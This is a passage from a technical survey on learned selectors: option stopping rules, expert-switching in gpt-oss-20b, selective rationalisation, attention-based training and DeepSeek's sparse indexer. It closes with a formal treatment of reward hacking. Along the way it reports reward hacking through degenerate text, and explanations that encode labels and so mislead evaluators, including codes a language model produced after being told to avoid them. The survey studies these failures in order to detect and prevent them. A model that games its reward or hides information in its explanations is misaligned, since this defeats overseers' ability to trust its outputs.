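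| 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

In Hero, almost any switching penalty scored far better than none. In Asterix, the best penalty is next to one of the worst in the table. Such jumps suggest a lot of noise between runs, so we can't use the table to pick a good penalty for any game. A simpler version, which ignores the penalty for later switches, scored more steadily, from 3,000 to 5,400 in Asterix and from 13,490 to 20,100 in Hero.

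The penalty also has to suit the scale of the rewards. Harb and colleagues note that its effect depends on its size relative to the state values, so multiplying every reward by ten would mean multiplying the penalty by ten too. Sun's router had a similar weakness because it compared raw advantages on different scales.

### Does learned stopping help?

A penalty for stopping can keep options long, but the agent may not benefit from longer options. The option-critic does better in FourRooms when it has more options. Researchers had found this encouraging, but *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) argues that the learned stopping rule did not contribute to the improvement.

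The gradient pushes the stopping rule towards continuing option $o$ in state $s$ if its value $Q(s,o)$ exceeds the state's value $V(s)$, and stopping otherwise. If the stopping rule and the policy over options use the same value estimates, and $V(s)$ is the largest of them, no option's value can exceed $V(s)$. The agent then provably behaves exactly like one that always stops. It stops even when the current option is the best, but this is harmless because the policy over options picks that option again.

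The result changes if the policy over options explores but the stopping rule does not. Liu and Jing consider a policy over options that uses UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried options. The stopping rule compares the estimates without the bonus. The policy over options may then favour a neglected option, but it can choose that option only if the current one stops.

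Their example has a single state and two options with two actions each. Each action of the good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while each action of the bad option always gives 1/2. The agent tries each action once, ending with the bad option. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so its estimate is 0 while the bad option's is 1/2. The bonus for the good option grows over time, and eventually the policy over options favours it. But the stopping rule compares only the estimates, 1/2 and 0, so the agent continues with the bad option. It never tries the good option again, so it never corrects the estimate, and it receives on average 1/4 less reward per step than the good option would give.

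Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. After $T$ steps, the regret in this example is at least

$$\frac{T-2}{64}$$

with the return-trained rule, and at most

$$64 \ln T + \tfrac12\Big(1 + \tfrac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)$$

if the agent always stops. After a million steps, that is at least 15,625 compared with at most 886. The bounds guarantee that always stopping is better only after about 44,000 steps. Starting each episode with a fresh choice of option does not remove the problem in general, because Liu and Jing construct a two-step task in which the regret still grows in proportion to $T$.

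Sutton, Precup and Singh proved earlier that interrupting an option whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing improves the return. Their theorem assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options, so it does not contradict the example, where the values are estimates and the stopping rule prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

The example is a worst case. When the current option is the best one, blocking exploration avoids losing reward, and Liu and Jing also give a case where the return-trained rule performs better. The original option-critic explores by picking a random option 10% of the time instead of using a bonus, so the theorem shows a possible cause of trouble, but not how often it occurs in practice.

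They repeated the FourRooms experiment with 350 random seeds per setting. The grid has 104 free cells, and the agent's moves either always work, sometimes slip it into a neighbouring cell, or sometimes teleport it to a random one. They also trained neural-network versions in two continuous mazes with the same floor plan, using 50 seeds each. Actions move the agent in the Direct maze and change its velocity in the Inertia maze. The table shows how much learned stopping changed the number of steps to the goal late in training, compared with always stopping. A negative number means learned stopping took fewer steps.

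| Environment | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reliable moves | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| Grid, slips 1/3 of the time | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
| Grid, slips 1/2 of the time | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
| Grid, teleports with probability 1/3 | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| Grid, teleports with probability 1/2 | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |
| Neural, Direct | +5.3% | +0.3% | −29.0% |
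| Neural, Inertia | −1.0% | +0.2% | +16.4% |

On the grid, learned stopping helped with two options and hurt with eight, and all ten 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Liu and Jing attribute this to there being more exploration to block when there are more options. The neural results do not support this explanation. Learned stopping appears to help most in Direct with eight options, where the theory predicts the most harm, although the interval runs from −59.0% to +20.2%. The only one of the six neural intervals that excludes zero is for Direct with two options, where learned stopping did slightly worse.

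These figures come from agents that were still exploring. Liu and Jing also froze trained grid agents and calculated their performance exactly, in a version of the task where the agent loses 1 point at every step. Averaged over the five kinds of movement, agents with learned stopping needed almost the same number of steps as agents that always stopped: 821, 377 and 117 with two, four and eight options, compared with 822, 384 and 122. So the effects in the table may reflect how the agents behaved during training more than what they learned, though the different reward may also explain the change.

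The abstract's claim that the learned rule "contributes nothing" is too strong, given the gains of 12% to 24% with two options. But adding options helps the agent that always stops just as much as it helps the agent with the learned rule. Since none of the always-stopping agent's options lasts longer than a step, the improvement from adding options must have another cause.

### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing find the cause in the sub-policies themselves. The original agent's sub-policies choose actions by a softmax, with each score divided by a temperature of 0.001. Combined with a learning rate of 0.25, this multiplies every advantage by 250. If a sub-policy starts with four equally likely actions, and the first one it tries has an estimated advantage of 0.008, that action's probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.71. An advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999.

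Once a sub-policy settles on one action in a state, it almost never tries the others, and the gradient for the favoured action shrinks almost to zero. When the only reward is at the goal, early estimates are close to arbitrary, so the sub-policy often settles on the wrong action. Liu and Jing call an option necrotic in a state if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take. FourRooms is small enough to solve exactly, so they could check every state.

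They tested a fix by training agents normally for 500 episodes and then making two copies of each. For the remaining 500 episodes, one copy continued as before and the other took a random action 10% of the time. Neither copy took these random actions in the final evaluation, so any difference had to come from what the copies had learned. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| Options | No random actions in training | 10% random actions from episode 500 |
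|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With one option, the repair helped on all 350 seeds, and that single option then did about as well as eight unrepaired ones. With eight options, the repair made performance slightly worse. Random actions during training also helped the neural agents with one option, cutting the steps they needed from 977 to 299 in one maze and from 970 to 250 in the other, where the limit is 1,000. The sub-policies in Inertia used a temperature of 0.5, so getting stuck does not require an extreme temperature.

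To explain why extra options help unrepaired agents, Liu and Jing counted necrotic states in the grid with a teleport probability of 1/2 and a cost for every step. A typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the options were not all necrotic in the same states, so the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59.0% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. The average number of steps fell from 959.5 with one option to 220.5 with eight.

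The policy over options contributed little to the agent's performance. With eight options, it preferred a necrotic option in 42.7% of states even though a usable one was available. Another 3.9% of states had no usable option, so it preferred a usable option in about 53% of states, compared with about 41% for random choice. The agent probably still made progress because the policy chose at random 10% of the time, so in any state with at least one usable option, it would eventually pick one and move on.

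Performance that improves as components are added doesn't show that the selector chooses well, because extra components can hide a fault they all share. The same is true of routers over expert networks. Liu and Jing suggest repairing the components first and then checking whether adding more still helps. In FourRooms it didn't. In the version with a penalty for every step, agents that explored throughout training took 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight.

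All these experiments use one floor plan, and counting necrotic states requires knowing the right actions. Bacon and colleagues had noticed that their Atari sub-policies quickly became deterministic and added an entropy bonus to prevent this, so those agents may have had fewer necrotic states.

### Training for predictable endings

If the return gives the stopping rule so little useful guidance, it might learn better from another objective. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, train stopping without any reference to reward. They minimise the entropy of the states in which an option ends,

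$$H(X_f\,|\,o) = -\sum_x P_o(x)\,\log P_o(x),$$

where $P_o(x)$ is the probability that option $o$ ends in state $x$, averaged over the states where it starts. This is 0 for an option that always ends at the same doorway, and 4.64 if it ends equally often in each of FourRooms' 104 cells. The average over starting states matters, because otherwise an option could score perfectly by stopping wherever it started.

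The agent learns a model that predicts where each option will end. After an option stops, the agent compares each earlier state on its path with the final state. Roughly, if the option ends in the earlier state more often than in the final one, training raises the probability of stopping in that earlier state. The reward still trains the sub-policies and the policy over options.

In a FourRooms task with a top-down image as input and a goal that moved every 20 episodes, this agent learned faster on average, across the settings tried for each, than an option-critic with a deliberation cost. Its options stopped in small, distinct regions, while the option-critic's tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere.

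This objective also has a trivial solution, which is an option that never stops. $P_o(x)$ is then zero for every state, so the objective is zero, its lowest possible value. Harutyunyan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every option eventually stops. Their agent did not learn the trivial solution, but they leave open how to guarantee the assumption in general.

The objective also doesn't guarantee that predictable endings improve the return. An option that always ends in a useless corner scores as well as one that always ends at a doorway. In a three-state example, training usually settled on the most visited state. That is a reasonable guess at a useful place to stop, but it comes from the learning dynamics rather than the objective. The reward limits the damage, since an option whose sub-policy acts well everywhere does no harm wherever it stops.

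Harutyunyan and colleagues built sets of four options for FourRooms, varying where the options led and how tightly their endings clustered, and measured how quickly a planning algorithm could use them to reach each possible goal. Sets with more predictable endings generally allowed faster planning. This evidence is a correlation, and because most of the options already headed for a definite target, it is weak evidence about options that end predictably in places nobody wants to reach. Even options with random behaviour and random endings sped up planning compared with single actions alone.

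Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, object that options which all end in the same region would never encourage exploration, however predictable they were. Their stopping rule instead maximises

$$H(X_f\,|\,X_s) - H(X_f\,|\,X_s, O),$$

where $X_s$ is the starting state and $O$ the option. This is large when endings vary from option to option but are predictable once the option is known. In a grid with two nearby goals worth 1 point and a distant one worth 2, their agent found the distant goal in most of ten trials. Option-critic agents found it occasionally, and an agent without options never did. In a later task with moving goals, an option-critic with all their other improvements did just as well, so the new stopping objective made no visible difference there. Kanagawa and Kaneko also report that they could not reliably reproduce the Termination Critic's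 results with their own implementation.

### Making language models switch experts less often

In these game and grid tasks, switching adds no overhead, and the deliberation cost serves to make options longer. In large language models, switching is worth avoiding when the experts do not all fit in a graphics processor's memory, because the system has to load missing experts whenever the router selects them. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies the option-critic to this problem.

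The experiments used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 32 experts in each layer and uses four of them for each token. An added controller in each layer keeps a set of 16 or 8 experts available, and the router must choose from that set. Each possible set is an option. The controller learns when to replace the set and which experts to load next, and it is penalised for switching by a term called the deliberation cost. Training also adjusts the model itself, unlike in designs that train a switching gate over a frozen model.

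The reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability under the original model minus the logarithm of its probability under the new one. On average, this penalises the new model for departing from the original. Degenerate, repetitive text can score well too. To prevent this reward hacking, the training text was drawn from a mixture with 20% weight on the original model.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 16 experts available. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU covers general knowledge, and MMMLU is the multilingual version of MMLU. The fixed sets come from pruning methods that permanently drop the other experts.

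| | Original model | Best fixed set | $\eta = 0.02$ | $\eta = 0.03$ | $\eta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | 79.5 | 55.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| MMMLU | 67.5 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Tokens with a switch | 55–59% | – | about 4% | about 1.3% | 1.2% |

At the lowest switching penalty, the model kept about 90% of its accuracy while switching at about 4% of tokens. With only 8 experts available, it lost much more accuracy, scoring 27.5% on MATH and switching at about 9% of tokens. Within this narrow range, a higher penalty consistently led to fewer switches and lower accuracy, a much more orderly pattern than in the Atari games. But each setting had only one training run and 200 questions per test, with margins of error of about 6 or 7 points.

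The learned stopping rule's contribution is less clear. Shen and Henderson started the controller with a switching probability of about 5%, so the final 4% is close to the starting value. The switching probabilities became more varied during training, which suggests that the controller learned to treat some tokens differently. Comparing it with a controller that switches at random on 4% of tokens would show whether the learned timing matters. The comparison with fixed sets also gives the new method an advantage, because Shen and Henderson retrained the model to work with its controller but did not retrain the pruned models.

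They estimate that keeping 16 experts per layer would save about 4.7 gibibytes of memory, or 37%, but they have not yet built a system that does this. They also chose the deliberation cost by hand. Setting it from the measured time needed to load an expert would make it part of the external objective, and its best value would no longer have to be found by trial and error.

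## Choosing which inputs to attend to

A selector can also choose which parts of the input reach the rest of the network. The simplest case is a pair of networks that classifies text. The selector takes a whole beer review and passes a few words to the predictor, which uses only those words to predict whether the review is positive. Training adjusts both networks to lower the predictor's loss, with a penalty that keeps the selection short. Researchers call this selective rationalisation because they want the chosen words to explain the label.

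These systems are classifiers, so they take no actions in an environment and collect no return. Their designers want both a correct label and a selection that contains the real evidence for it, but the loss measures only the label. Human readers have marked the evidence in some of the reviews, so researchers can measure how much the selection differs from it.

### A code made of punctuation

Suppose half of the reviews are positive and every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The selector could classify each review, then pass on a comma if the review is positive and a full stop if it is negative. The predictor would only have to learn which label each mark stands for.

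A comma picked at random carries no information about the label, so the predictor's loss could not fall below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With the code, if the selector classifies 90% of reviews correctly, the predictor does too, and its loss can fall to 0.33. A selector that didn't use the code might pass on the most informative word, such as "stale". If that word let the predictor get 85% of reviews right, its loss would be about 0.42. The code therefore gives a lower loss than the informative word while passing on only one character.

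The labels under the code are as accurate as they appear, and only the explanation is worthless. This differs from module collapse, where the loss stays higher than necessary, because here the loss falls even though the designers miss one of their aims.

Yu and colleagues (2019) call this degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They trained the standard method on comments about a beer's appearance and found that it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". They suspect that some colours had come to signal a positive label and others a negative one. On new reviews, the classifier that read only the selected words was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for one that read the full text.

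Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words left behind. If $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ is the third network's, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0),$$

which is zero only if the remaining words are less informative than the chosen ones by a margin $h$. A punctuation code leaves all the evidence behind, so it incurs the penalty.

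They also gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text, which makes a code easier to learn. The table gives percentages. The first two columns come from reviews of several aspects of a beer, with 10% of the words selected, and the last comes from comments on appearance alone.

| Selector | Accuracy | Selected words that humans had marked | Accuracy from the words left behind |
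|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.05 | 86.14 | 74.6 |
| Standard, with third network | 83.45 | 86.54 | 73.2 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 85.8 |
| Given the predicted label, with third network | 86.16 | 85.67 | 73.6 |

The selector that received the label had the highest accuracy but made the worst selections. The words it left out predicted the label almost as well as the whole text. The third network fixed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by about one point. It made little difference to the standard selector, which suggests that the standard selector was not relying much on a code in these tests.

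### One pixel is enough

A selection can carry a lot of information. With 20 words there are over a million possible selections, and the predictor can learn a separate answer for each. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that selecting one feature can be enough to convey the label. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature adds a penalty to the loss, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor never selects more than one feature.

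One experiment tested L2X, an existing method, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The selector passed a single pixel to the predictor, which identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A network that saw the whole image was correct 97.8% of the time.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random selections that keep each pixel with probability 1/2. These selections are unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn that a certain pixel position signals a seven and has to use the pixels' values. Given the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified the digit 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

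Their remedy, REAL-X, uses the same idea in training. The predictor learns only from random selections, and the selector learns to choose pixels from which that predictor predicts accurately. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty but trains the two networks together. INVASE, an existing method, also trains them jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
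|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. But REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison, because its predictor was trained in exactly the same way as EVAL-X. The judgements of the two radiologists are more independent. They ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, while the three joint methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

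Joint training can also lead a selector to omit a feature that matters. In three artificial datasets, one number determined which of two rules produced the label, and the rules used the remaining numbers. A selector can use the deciding number to pick the right rule's inputs and pass on only those, so that the predictor infers the rule from which inputs it receives. The joint methods selected the deciding number 24% to 62% of the time. REAL-X always selected it, although a larger share of its selections was irrelevant than with INVASE or BASE-X.

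Later work has shown that EVAL-X can miss codes, so a high score is weaker evidence that an explanation is honest than a low score is that it is encoded. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes deliberately encoded explanations that pass EVAL-X's thresholds, including one kind built by querying the evaluating model. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli and colleagues (2024) prove that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank honest explanations above encoded ones, and propose a score that does. They also found codes in explanations written by a language model, even though they had told it to avoid codes.

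In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied how a code might begin. They trained a selector only to keep its selections short, so it passed on an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on them, so the fragments contained little real evidence.

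The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor was mostly memorising. A selector trained on the loss could still turn a chance association into a code for the label. If the predictor happens to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the selector lowers the loss by passing on more full stops from positive reviews, and the next predictor update strengthens the association.

Liu and colleagues interrupt this loop with an attacker, a second selector that looks for words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. In this example, a full stop from a negative review would do that. They then train the predictor to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker finds. The overlap between the first selector's choices and the human markings improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100. All nine used the same single random seed, so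 the smaller gains could be noise.

### Locking onto the wrong sentence

The selector and predictor can also get stuck without using a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) gives an example with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The table shows the loss for each combination.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
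|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If both networks start on the second sentence, the loss is 2. Switching only the selector raises it to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20. Both would have to change to reach the best loss of 1. The 2021 paper calls this interlocking.

Gradual change does not help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector picks the first sentence, and suppose the better of the two predictors is always available. The loss is then

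$$\min\big(\pi + 20(1-\pi),\; 10\pi + 2(1-\pi)\big).$$

The loss rises from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, then falls to 1. The paper proves that the loss is concave in general. For a fixed predictor, the loss is an average over selections, so it is linear in their probabilities, and minimising linear functions over predictors gives a concave function. Always selecting any one sentence can therefore be a local minimum.

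The researchers provoked the failure by first training the predictor for up to 20 epochs on only the opening sentence of each beer review. This sentence is usually about appearance, while the label concerned aroma or palate. After 20 epochs on aroma, the standard method then selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of test reviews, although that sentence contained the marked evidence in only 0.5%. Accuracy was still 76.8%. On palate, it selected the opening sentence every time.

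Their remedy, A2R, trains the selector through a second predictor that receives a weighted mixture of the whole text. Every sentence with some weight contributes to this mixture, so the second predictor can learn from the better sentence before the selector chooses it. The first predictor receives only the selected text and sends no gradient to the selector, but another loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close.

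A2R halved the error on aroma, selecting the opening sentence in 41.5% of reviews, but on palate it still selected that sentence in 97.0% of reviews. On ordinary data, without the deliberate bad start, overlap with the human markings rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that such methods reduce interlocking but don't eliminate it. To avoid it, they train the two networks separately and find the selector with a genetic search, which doesn't need gradients.

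The two failures would affect an agent differently. Suppose the spacecraft's selector computed the best engine burst and encoded it in its choice of sensor readings. The craft would land just as well, but the chosen readings would mislead anyone who took them as an explanation. Interlocking could lower the return by leaving the policy without the readings it needs.

### Attention as a policy

Attention layers in language models choose inputs less sharply, giving every earlier token a weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts those weights only through their effect on the model's output. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that acts on the weights directly, in a model that answers questions about images and videos.

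For each generated token, they average the last layer's attention over all its heads. This gives a distribution $p_\theta$ over the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image. They compare it with the distribution $p_{\text{old}}$ from when the model generated the answer, and add

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t\, D(p_\theta^t \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}^t)\big]$$

to the GRPO loss. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are equal and never exceeds $\log 2$. If the answer had a positive advantage, minimising this term keeps attention close to its old pattern. If the advantage was negative, the term pushes attention away from that pattern.

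The model samples answer tokens, not attention patterns, although Li and colleagues call the attention distribution a policy. The divergence term also does not work like a policy gradient. At the first update after the model generates a batch, $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{old}}$, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The term has an effect only after the ordinary loss has changed the attention distribution.

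Suppose attention was split equally between two image regions and the ordinary loss has moved it to 0.6 and 0.4. A positive advantage now pulls the weights back towards 0.5, and a negative one pushes them further apart, even if the second region was the relevant one. The term mostly regulates how quickly attention changes and does not measure which region is more useful.

The model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, trained on 51,200 questions and received a reward for matching the correct answer exactly and for using the right format. It scored higher than ordinary GRPO on all eight image tests and on six of seven video tests. On V\*, which requires finding small details in large images, the score was 73.3 compared with 68.6, and on ChartQA, which has questions about charts, it was 86.4 compared with 81.7. (The paper's text gives gains of 5.8 and 2.8 points for these two tests, but its table gives 4.7 for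 both.)

GRPO alone left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning on six of the eight image tests, while the new method improved it on all eight. The divergence term could also produce this result just by slowing harmful changes. Giving the divergence a constant positive weight, regardless of the advantage, would show whether the improvement depends on the reward.

The paper presents the method partly as a remedy for reward hacking but reports no test for it. Good scores on other benchmarks are some evidence against narrow overfitting, and an exact-match reward is harder to exploit than a learned one. But the scores don't establish that the model attends to the relevant parts of the image.

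*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention to divide credit among the tokens of an answer. A frozen copy of the model supplies the reference attention, and the answer's average advantage stays the same. The method gates the learning signal, but no loss trains attention to match the reference.

### Sampling the attention mask

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, make attention a sampled action. Their models generate images and videos by removing noise in steps. At one step, in some of the layers, each block of the picture always attends to itself and its neighbours, and the program decides at random whether it also attends to each of the other blocks. The probability of keeping a block is

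$$p = \sigma(z/T + \beta_0),$$

where $z$ measures how well the two blocks match according to the model's own attention, $T$ and $\beta_0$ are constants, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The action is the resulting set of yes-or-no choices, called a mask.

The program generates two pictures from the same prompt and initial noise, so only their masks differ. If a reward model scores them 7.2 and 7.0, their advantages are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ before rescaling. Training then makes the first mask more likely and the second less likely. A stop-gradient keeps the advantages fixed during the update.

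The loss is divided by a planned number of blocks rather than the number the mask kept. Shen and colleagues point out that a mask therefore cannot rescale its own loss by keeping more blocks.

After training, the researchers remove the masks and let every block attend to every other one. The method works only if what the model learned with masks carries over to full attention, which it did on the video model Wan2.2. The reward with full attention rose by about 3 within 15 training steps and stayed near that level until step 50. Each step used 128 videos, compared with 512 for methods that explore by adding noise to the generation process. The full run took 25.4 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO, one of those methods, took 75.4 to reach the version the researchers evaluated.

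The paper states one limit: the update uses the exact probability of the recorded masks but not the exact gradient of the whole generation and reward process. Reward exploitation is a bigger concern here than with exact-match answers because the image model learns from HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences. A picture can score higher with such a model without looking better to people. The video model had the best overall score on VBench, a separate benchmark, which is a partial check on this.

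### DeepSeek's indexer

The lightning indexer in *DeepSeek-V3.2* chooses inputs at a much larger scale, and neither a reward nor the language model's loss trains it directly. It is designed to save computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The indexer uses little compute to score the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128K-token text, that is about one token in 64.

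For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s).$$

The indexer computes the weights $w_{t,j}$ and the vectors $q_{t,j}$ from the current token and the vector $k_s$ from the earlier token. The sum runs over a few indexer heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The indexer learns to imitate the main attention. The program adds up the main attention weights over all heads and normalises them to get a target distribution $p_t$. The indexer's loss is

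$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\big),$$

which is smallest when the two distributions match. The gradient for each score is the indexer's softmax weight minus the target. For example, if the target for three tokens is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the indexer gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the gradients are 0, $-0.3$ and $+0.3$. Training raises the second score and lowers the third, whether or not either token helps to predict the next word.

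DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages, starting from its existing model V3.1-Terminus:

| Stage | What trains | Main attention | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense warm-up | The indexer only | All earlier tokens | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Sparse training | The indexer and the main model | 2,048 selected tokens | 15,000 | 943.7 billion |

In the second stage, DeepSeek detaches the indexer's input. The indexer learns only from $\mathcal{L}^I$, and the main model learns only from the language-modelling loss. This prevents the indexer from learning a code like the one with punctuation, because better predictions do not lower its loss. Target Decoupling keeps the router out of the policy's training by removing the router, whereas DeepSeek keeps its selector and trains it with a separate loss.

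Even without gradients passing between them, the indexer determines which tokens the main model attends to, and the main model's attention sets the indexer's target. In the second stage, the loss covers only the selected tokens, so an indexer that wrongly omits a token can match the target perfectly on the rest and get no correction for the omission. It can still improve on such tokens by learning from similar ones it did select, but the warm-up gives it a sound start by comparing its output with the target across all tokens.

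Later training, including reinforcement learning, uses sparse attention in the same way. The reward therefore presumably affects the indexer only by changing the attention that it imitates.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance in its experimental sparse model, V3.2-Exp, compared with V3.1-Terminus on either short or long texts. The two scored about the same in November 2025 on ChatbotArena, where users compare models' answers. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test with long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench. So choosing 2,048 tokens this way does little visible harm. But the sparse model also had over 900 billion tokens of extra training, which may have made up for some bad choices. These comparisons also do not test whether another selection rule would do better.

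### Attention weight and usefulness

The indexer's proxy is attention weight, which can differ from usefulness. Suppose the main attention drops token $j$ and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. With $b_j$ again the rate at which extra weight on token $j$ raises the loss, and $\bar b$ the weighted average of these rates, the loss changes by approximately

$$\frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,(\bar b - b_j).$$

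Dropping a token with a weight of 0.30 and $\bar b - b_j = 0.01$ raises the loss by about 0.004. Dropping one with a weight of only 0.02 but $\bar b - b_j = 1$ raises it by about 0.02, five times as much. If $b_j$ is above the average $\bar b$, dropping the token lowers the loss.

Summing attention across heads creates a smaller gap. An indexer that keeps 2,048 tokens and perfectly imitates the summed attention would keep every token with more than 1/2,048 of the total, or about 0.05%, because fewer than 2,048 tokens can exceed that share. But if only one of a layer's 100 heads attends to a token, and that head gives the token 4% of its attention, the token's share of the total is 0.04%. The indexer might drop the token even if that head does something important.

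*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) measured how well the selection in a similar model matched full attention. Only 56% to 66% of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 that full attention weighted most heavily, but the selection kept 95% to 98% of the total attention weight. The indexer's selection therefore differed from full attention's mostly in tokens that had little weight. This is good evidence that the indexer imitated full attention successfully, but it doesn't show whether the omitted tokens were useful.

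Other recent work also treats attention as the standard. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) trains its indexer with the same kind of loss and calls the attention weights a "token-importance distribution". *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out that this loss alone does little to set the order of tokens near the cut-off, where the order decides which ones the model sees. It adds a term that rewards matching the ranking given by an existing indexer's scores. Both papers make the indexer imitate its target more closely, but neither checks whether the target is a good measure of which tokens matter.

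A direct test of the indexer's ranking would remove tokens one at a time and compare the ranking with how much each removal raises the language-modelling loss. Training an indexer on that loss would target usefulness more directly. However, choosing the top 2,048 tokens has no gradient, as with expert routers, so designers would need a softer selection or random exploration like that of Shen and colleagues. Such an indexer could lower its loss only by improving the model's predictions, but it could also get stuck on poor early choices, as the sentence selectors did.

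## How far this resembles reward hacking

Sun calls the temporal router's failure "related in spirit to reward hacking", except that it occurs where the agent combines its horizons rather than in the reward. Collapse onto one expert or a code made of punctuation might also count as reward hacking, depending on how the term is defined.

### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions, for example a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

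$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ improves the proxy and lowers the true return. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms that matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of policy that raises the proxy lowers the true return. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

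In this definition, "optimising" the proxy means any search that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy return, such as gradient descent. The agent therefore needs no intention or understanding, which makes the definition easy to apply to a selector.

For a gate on the learning signal, the proxy is the surrogate $L(\theta, \phi)$, the true objective is the return $J(\theta)$, and gradient descent is the optimiser. The definition needs one extension, because this proxy depends on the selector's parameters $\phi$ as well as the policy's parameters $\theta$. The action in the earlier example has a short-horizon advantage of $+0.2$ and a long-horizon advantage of $-3.0$. Suppose that the long-horizon estimate is right and the batch contains no other action from that state. Moving all the weight to the short head raises the sample's contribution from $-1.4$ to $+0.2$ but leaves the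 return unchanged, so this step alone is not hacking. If the policy then raises the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the contribution rises to 0.24 but the expected return from that state falls by 0.6, so only the two steps together satisfy the definition.

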